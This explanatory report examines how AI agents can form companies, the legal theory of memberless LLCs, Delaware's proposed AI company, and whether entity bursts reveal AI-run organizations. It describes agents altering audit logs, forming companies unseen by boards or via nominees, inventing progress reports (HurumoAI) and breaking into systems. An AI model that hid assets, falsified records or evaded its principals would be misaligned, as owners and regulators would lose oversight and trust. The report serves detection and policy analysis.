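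By August 2026, an AI agent could order the formation of a company through several commercial services. One of them, Naïve, sells tools for businesses run by agents. It checks the operator's identity and collects a fee, then sends the order to doola, a company-formation business that accepts orders from other firms' software.

To form a company, the agent sends Naïve's server a short message with the reference number of a completed identity check, the state, an industry code, a description of the business, possible names and a postal address. Naïve's example is a Wyoming company called Lumen Letters, described as a "Faceless YouTube business". Every order includes an application for an EIN, which Naïve says usually arrives within 48 hours.

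Meow, a San Francisco startup, combines company formation with banking. The Miami Herald reported that Meow's customers could get a company, a tax number (EIN) and a bank account from a single typed instruction, but Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* acknowledges that fully automated formation built for agents "doesn't exist yet". An agent can do the research, sign up for accounts and set up payment cards. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, an agent running on Anthropic's AI model Claude prepares the bank application while the EIN is pending, and a partner bank reviews the application before opening the account.

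A service called Clawprint divides the roles more explicitly. According to its listing on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, a human "sponsor" legally owns the company and passes the identity check, while an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, delegates authority to the agent. The advertised cost is about $150, and the process takes three to ten days. ClawHub has flagged the listing for suspicious patterns, so it is better evidence of how such a company could be organized than of whether Clawprint works.

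Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends a separate company for each agent, partly so that an operator doesn't have to divide income and expenses between agents that share a company. Someone who followed this advice for 30 agents would own 30 companies for bookkeeping reasons. Meow has a commercial interest in the advice, since each company would have its own Meow account.

### Steps that still need a human

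The identity check is the firmest requirement. According to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, the agent sends the company's beneficial owner a link to enter a Social Security number, photograph a driver's licence and take a selfie. Meow describes this as the one step in opening the account that needs a human "by design, not by limitation". According to Meow's *Founder Identity Verification*, a foreign founder without a US taxpayer number can use a passport and an address check instead, and the partner bank decides whether that is enough.

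These checks establish who is behind the company, but not who will run it. Meow also has the owner decide what the agent may do with the company's money. An owner who grants broad permissions at the start could then give the business little attention.

Payment is a weaker barrier. Naïve's system creates a payment page and waits for the operator to pay, but an agent with its own card could presumably make the payment itself.

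The EIN application must name a "responsible party", the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Unless the applicant is a government body, the IRS does not accept another company in this role, and software has no taxpayer number. Manfred's application therefore either named a person or was inaccurate.

In 2012 the IRS limited each responsible party to one new Employer Identification Number (EIN) a day, across all application methods. One person would therefore need 50 days to obtain EINs for 50 companies. That person could still form all 50 on the same day, because state registries do not require an EIN first. An LLC with one owner and no employees can often use the owner's tax number instead of an EIN.

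A federal ownership report could also have required someone to name a human, but in 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from filing one.

### Companies without members

The owners of an LLC are its members. Law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an LLC could continue without any, leaving software in control. His method has three steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
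2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a program decides.
3. The founder resigns, so no human remains who is entitled to overrule the program.

Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model law that Bayern used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement could change. He also described an alternative in which two LLCs own each other and the founder leaves both. An entity graph would show this pair as a closed loop of ownership with no person attached.

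Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* in 2023. As summarized in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the argument is that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning but warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. An algorithm could also trade through a company without revealing that it is an algorithm. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller. If one state banned such companies, they could move to another that wanted the registration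 fees.

The legal argument for companies without members has weaknesses. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company with no members dissolves unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days. Even where a statute looks more permissive, a court might refuse to enforce an operating agreement after everyone who made it has left. Legislators assumed that companies would have members, and judges have rarely had to decide what happens to a company without them.

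Even if the argument is right, practical obstacles remain. A founder who resigns has to tell the IRS within 60 days that the responsible party has changed, but would have nobody to name as a replacement. A bank that learned of the resignation could close the company's account. Both obstacles depend on someone reporting the change, though, and the founder would already have passed the identity checks.

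### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal would create a legal form for AI-run businesses, which would still have owners. Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 to develop a testing programme for AI, including its use in corporate governance, according to the State of Delaware's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. A year later, Nay and Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the proposed legal form, called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Nay also runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the plan.

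An AI agent would manage an AIC's daily affairs. At the agent's direction, the company could own property, take on debts and sue in its own name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe these controls:

- **One member:** a person or an entity must keep the company adequately capitalized. The member is not liable for its debts, except after failing to fund it properly or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.
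- **Activity log:** the company must keep a record of what it does.
- **Admission committee:** the members include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, and outside lawyers and technologists.
- **Disclosure:** the company must tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain.
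- **Suspension:** officials can suspend the company, revoke its authorization or ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it.

An AIC could not engage in banking. Its agent would also have to check each proposed action against limits built into its software, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken.

Accounts of the 30-month limit differ. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the programme ends after 30 months, while *‘Not putting brakes on’*, from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, describes a 30-month application period. Fasken, in the most detailed account, describes a 30-month programme, tests that generally last no more than 24 months, and a law that expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

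At the end of November 2026, no AIC could yet exist under this proposal because the draft was still waiting for Delaware's legislature to return in January 2027.

### Liability, capital and the log

Critics mostly object to the liability shield. If an AIC with $50,000 caused $400,000 of damage, the victims could collect only $50,000, provided that amount counted as adequate capital and the member had done nothing wrong. Fasken asks whether riskier businesses should need more capital, insurance or a guarantee from a parent company.

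Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also asked for documents about the plan's development and safety risks, according to *لا بشر على كرسي المدير.. ديلاوير تختبر شركات يقودها الذكاء الاصطناعي بالكامل* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Patibanda-Sanchez responded to such concerns by saying that Delaware wants to define where liability falls, not to remove it.

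Ordinary limited liability already protects shareholders in much the same way. But an ordinary company has managers who can lose their jobs or go to prison, which deters wrongdoing even when the company cannot pay. Much of the law also depends on what a company's people knew or intended. The draft deals with this through presumptions about the AI's knowledge and intentions, but Fasken considers it uncertain how these presumptions would work.

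Supporters argue that AI-run businesses will appear anyway and will move offshore if they cannot be set up legally at home. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea. But agents can already work for companies with human managers, so Delaware has options besides this bill and no regulation. The idea is "a solution in search of a problem", according to David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

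Delaware also has a financial motive. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Texas and Nevada are competing for its companies. Patibanda-Sanchez has cited potential income from AICs as part of the rationale. LoPucki expected this competition between states to undermine regulation.

The activity log matters most for opacity to principals, because a member who does not manage the company would depend heavily on it to know what the company owned and owed. An agent able to alter the log could hide transactions from the company's owner as well as from the state. Fasken cites recent reports of agents manipulating records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. A log that the agent can add entries to but not alter, on a system that somebody else controls,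 would be safer. Even then, a reviewer would need bank statements or other outside records to find transactions the agent never entered.

The power to own property would presumably include owning shares, so an AIC's agent might be able to form subsidiaries without the member signing anything. The committee could prevent this by adding the formation of subsidiaries to the actions the software must block.

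### Ohio's contrary bill

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would take the opposite approach. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill had not become law by mid-2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends in December 2026.

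The ban would still allow a person to use an agent to prepare company filings or advise a human manager. It might also have little effect on a company formed in Delaware, because American courts usually apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal management.

### What registries record about the filer

Ordinary company records give little sign that software prepared them. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign the document that forms an LLC. The document must state the company's name and its statutory agent (Ohio's term for a registered agent). The section does not require the filer to disclose whether software chose the company's name, completed the form or will run the business.

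Topograph's *American Innovations Unlimited, LLC*, a data vendor's copy of an Ohio register entry from May 2026, shows the company's legal form, status, registration date and document number, but not how the filing was prepared. Ohio also does not require LLCs to publicly disclose their owners or managers, as attorney Ken Laino noted on LexBlog in 2015.

A formation service may have more information. Naïve's server, for example, receives the agent's order and the reference number of the human's identity check, so its records could link a company to both. Investigators could ask for those records, as they asked Mossack Fonseca about its clients. The records would still not show whether the human chose to form the company or merely approved the agent's request.

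An AIC would be easier to recognize because it would have its own legal form and have to identify itself to the people it dealt with. But this would reveal only the companies that applied to join Delaware's programme. An ordinary LLC whose owner let an agent make every decision would look the same on the register as one run by a person.

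## Would a burst of new entities reveal an AI-run organization?

An ordinary company run by an AI agent looks the same on the register as one run by a person, so searches for AI-run organizations have to rely on indirect signs. A rapid, unexplained rise in the number of a group's legal entities is a poor sign. Even on generous assumptions, more than 99 percent of the groups it flagged would be false alarms. It would also miss some real cases, because an AI-run organization could escape its principals' control without forming any companies.

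### Where the worry comes from

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in his essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that automates management, and the most automated ones outcompete the rest. They increasingly trade with one another and stop using banks, so auditors lose the paper trail. Even the "concerned and overwhelmed" board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. Critch and Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), where audits again reveal little.

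The story contains many companies but no burst of subsidiaries. The boards no longer understand what their companies are doing, though they still know how many there are. The closest thing to a burst is in a variant where the number of DAOs grows from five to dozens in a month, and one later buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. The DAOs could multiply without registering anywhere, but purchases of major companies would be hard to miss.

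*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they depend on human work, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces the workers, even if no AI system seeks power. The paper touches on legal entities only briefly, mentioning that some AI systems might effectively own themselves and listing limits on AI ownership of assets among possible remedies. It suggests measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much they spend unsupervised. It also suggests tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow it, but proposes no similar measure for corporate structures.

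*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts this gradual loss of influence with the sudden takeovers in older accounts of AI risk. If influence is lost gradually, there is no particular reason to expect a sudden rise in the number of companies.

LoPucki points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that an algorithm could lawfully create any number of legal entities, in some places within an hour and for as little as $70, and could pass money through layers of shell companies. But he is writing about companies with no human controllers, which have no principals in the usual sense to hide anything from.

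LoPucki also expects little help from public records. His best suggestion for detection is to require every company to name its beneficial owner. A company run by an algorithm would have to admit it or name a false owner, and investigators could then check whether that person plausibly ran the company. This method examines who controls each company rather than counting companies. Neither LoPucki nor Critch proposes looking for a burst of new entities, an idea that combines LoPucki's concern about shell companies with Critch's bewildered boards.

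### No documented case

As of November 2026, there is no known documented case of an AI system forming legal entities without its principals' knowledge. ClawBank itself announced Manfred's company, so even if its account is accurate, the company was not hidden from the people behind it.

The agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 misused computer systems, not company registries. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. It also mentions an attack on the software registry RubyGems, which independent researchers traced to OpenAI agents, and more than 16,500 scans against the United Nations.

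A small experiment shows how AI agents can mislead the person in charge without forming any new entities. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a startup, HurumoAI, with himself as chief executive and AI agents as co-chief executive and department heads. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that one agent described progress on development work that never happened, and another claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. After Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down.

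The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists, since a well-hidden company would be hard to discover. It also means nobody has data on whether AI-run organizations form companies in bursts.

### Five premises

For a burst to reveal an AI-run organization whose principals cannot see its structure, five things would have to be true:

1. The organization would gain from having more separate entities.
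2. It could form them.
3. Its principals would not see them.
4. Public records would show them.
5. An outsider could rule out ordinary causes.

### Motive and means

LoPucki gives a clear account of what an algorithm could gain from many companies. If it controlled identical companies in three jurisdictions, a court order against one would not affect the other two. He also imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning such companies. An algorithm with a company in each could expect one to survive. (If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65 percent.)

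This protection works only if courts treat the companies as separate. LoPucki notes that a court may disregard the separation if the same person controls them all, and subsidiaries of one parent could face a similar problem. An organization trying to escape control would therefore prefer companies with no visible link to itself. An outsider would see some new, apparently unrelated companies, but the group would not seem to grow.

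An AI-run organization that isn't trying to escape anyone may need no new companies, because the company it already operates through can sign contracts, own property and hold a bank account. Shawn Bayern similarly argued that software can already do much of what a company can if one person or existing company is willing to cooperate. The organization might still form subsidiaries to limit liability or raise money, but human managers form them for the same reasons.

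Registration can also make an agent easier to find. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". If so, an agent trying to avoid attention has a reason not to form a company.

It is easier to show that an AI agent could form companies than that it would have a reason to. Agents can already order companies through commercial formation services if a human passes the identity check. Inside a large corporate group, an agent might have an easier route, because an in-house lawyer who signs dozens of routine formation papers a month could sign one more without asking why. The lawyer, at least, would have seen the new company's name, even if no director of the parent had.

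### Visible to the public but not to the board

A new company that the public can see is hard to hide from the board. Directors can search the same registries as anyone else, and can also demand bank statements, tax returns and registered agents' annual bills. An outsider would learn of new companies before the board only if directors did not look or relied on an incomplete list.

A burst of new entities could reveal an AI-run organization. Lehman's managers had a list of companies but depended on shared systems to know what each one held. Automated reporting could make the list itself less reliable. Ratliff estimated that 10 percent of what his agents told him was made up, and the agents later recalled their inventions as true. A board that asked similar agents for a list of subsidiaries might get one that includes companies that don't exist and omits some that do.

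Public records are also weakest for small, new and inactive companies. A US parent can usually leave them out of Exhibit 21, and many never need an LEI. The British register would do better, because a search could soon find 40 British subsidiaries formed directly below one parent, with the parent named as their controller. The same search would find nothing if an agent formed the 40 companies through nominees in a tax haven. A burst of new entities would therefore work best as a signal for organizations that made no effort to hide.

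Even when the companies are visible, public filings do not show what the principals know. The board might have approved all 40 British subsidiaries one by one, or let the finance director form companies for a certain type of deal without reporting each one. An agent might also have formed them without telling anyone senior. The filings could be identical in all three cases, because a registry records who signed the papers and who holds office in the new company, but not which directors of the parent knew about it.

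A board that has delegated the decision may be unable to name any of the 40 companies. This isn't opacity to principals if the finance director can give the board a complete and accurate list when it asks, but an outsider can't request that list.

### Ordinary bursts

Many businesses form companies in batches as a matter of routine:

| Cause | Why many companies appear together | Where an outsider might find the explanation |
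|---|---|---|
| Fund launch | The manager may need the fund itself, a company to run it, separate vehicles for foreign investors and a holding company for each investment | A financial regulator's list of funds |
| Securitization | A lender moves each pool of loans into a new entity that issues bonds | The bond prospectus |
| Property | An investor puts each building into its own company, so that a mortgage on one does not endanger the others | Land and mortgage records |
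| Acquisition | The target's subsidiaries all join the buyer's group on the same day | A stock exchange announcement, or formation dates long before the deal |
| Data centers | A developer may form a project company for each site, and others for its land, power supply or equipment | Planning and electricity applications |

Data centers are an especially difficult case because the companies that commission them include the leading AI developers, which an analyst looking for AI-run organizations would probably check first. A year of heavy construction could produce the same burst of new entities that the analyst expects from an AI-run organization.

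AI tools will probably make ordinary bursts more common, especially if owners follow Meow's advice to give every agent its own LLC. TechRadar reports that the investor Mark Cuban has urged governors to let anyone incorporate using an AI agent. As forming a company gets easier, a burst becomes weaker evidence of who is in charge.

A group can seem to add entities only because it has started publishing a fuller list of subsidiaries or because an analyst's matching program has improved. Similarly, Google seemed to shrink when it shortened its list.

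An outsider can exclude some of these causes, but "unexplained" only means the outsider has found no explanation. A private fund or family property business may never publish one. A known cause doesn't rule out an AI-run organization either, since an agent could form companies for a genuine securitization and still keep the board uninformed.

### How often the flag would be wrong

The base rate is the share of a population that has the property in question. When it is very low, even a fairly accurate signal produces mostly false alarms.

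Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 corporate groups are AI-run and have structures that their principals cannot see, and that an analyst flags every group with an unexplained burst of new entities. This catches 80 percent of the 100 groups but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 999,900. The result is 80 correct flags and 19,998 false alarms, so an investigator would have to examine about 250 flagged groups, on average, to find one of the 100.

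In this example, the burst raises the probability that a group is AI-run in this way from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 250. But all these numbers are invented, and an 80 percent detection rate is generous. There is no documented case of such a group, so the true number could be zero, in which case every flag would be wrong.

A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the burst. This means that among ordinary groups, those with a burst are no more likely than the others to show the second signal, and that the same holds among the 100. Suppose the second signal also catches 80 percent of the groups sought and wrongly marks 2 percent of the rest, and the analyst now flags only groups with both:

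| What the analyst requires | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| A burst and an independent second signal | 64 | 400 | 14% |
| A burst and a second signal with the same ordinary causes | 64 | 5,999 | 1% |

With an independent signal, the investigator would need to examine only about seven groups to find one, but the search would miss 36 of the 100 instead of 20.

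The last row assumes that 30 percent of the groups with an innocent burst also show the second signal, instead of 2 percent. A shared address would be such a signal, because a fund manager that forms 20 companies in a week will probably register them all at the same office. The address therefore adds little evidence beyond the burst itself. Formation on the same day and shared directors have the same weakness.

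A better second signal would come from a different kind of evidence, such as large payments that no human approved. These are close to the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues want to measure. But outsiders can seldom see such payments, and the most helpful signals are mainly available to people who already have access to the organization.

### Losing control without new companies

An AI-run organization could move beyond its principals' understanding without forming any new companies. Suppose a group has 12 companies, and its board lets AI agents handle purchasing. Over two years the agents sign 3,000 contracts, including long leases on computing equipment and agreements that let suppliers' agents set prices. They also open new accounts at the group's existing banks and move some of its money to new blockchain addresses. The board could lose track of what the group owns and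 owes, even though company registries would still list the same 12 companies.

Critch's production web develops in much this way, as its companies change how they make decisions, whom they trade with and what currency they use. Ooki DAO's founders likewise handed over control of a trading platform without registering a new entity.

If most AI-run organizations behaved like this, a burst would be a weaker signal than the earlier example suggests. Suppose only 10 of the 100 formed companies in bursts. The analyst would still get 19,998 false alarms but would find only those 10, so 0.05 percent of flags would be right. A steady entity count would not be reassuring either, because the other 90 would not show a burst.

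### Comparing the board's list with an independent one

A more direct test is to compare the board's list of companies with one compiled by someone else. An auditor, a supervisor or a board worried about its own information could do this, but an outsider would need the board's cooperation.

The auditor has to compile the second list without help from the staff or AI agents who maintain the board's list. The auditor would search registries and LEI records for the group's name, directors and addresses, then go through tax filings, bank statements and registered agents' bills. Whoever maintains the board's list should hand over a copy before the comparison begins, so that nobody can quietly add a missing company. Both lists need the same date and the same definition of control, and the auditor should match companies by registry number where possible.

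| Result | Possible innocent explanation | What it could mean otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists, with the same details | The board's record is correct | The board may know the company exists but not what it does |
| On both lists, with different owners, directors or assets | One record is out of date | The board may misunderstand who controls the company or what it holds |
| Only on the independent list | A false match, or a recent purchase that staff have not yet entered | Someone may have formed a company without telling the board |
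| Only on the board's list | The company is in a registry that publishes little | The company may have closed, or may never have existed |
| On neither list | There is no such company | Someone may have hidden a company from both the board and the auditor |

Suppose the board's list has 205 companies and the auditor's has 212, with 198 in common. Seven companies appear only on the board's list. Registry certificates confirm that all seven exist in jurisdictions that do not publish owners, so they are opaque to outsiders but not to the board. Of the 14 that appear only on the auditor's list, six are unrelated companies with similar names, five are recent purchases, two are joint ventures that the group does not control, and one is a company that nobody on the board recognises.

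This single company is better evidence of opacity to principals than a burst of 300 companies that the board can account for. The test also works when a group has hardly grown. It cannot find a company missing from both lists, but the auditor might find signs of it by tracing large payments to recipients that nobody can identify.

The auditor would still have to find out how the unrecognised company came to exist. A manager might have bought it for a deal that fell through and forgotten to report it. To attribute the company to an AI agent, the auditor would need the original order, the payment and the login records, kept on a system that the agent could not alter. If those records showed that an agent had placed the order, the auditor would have to find out whether a manager had told it to.
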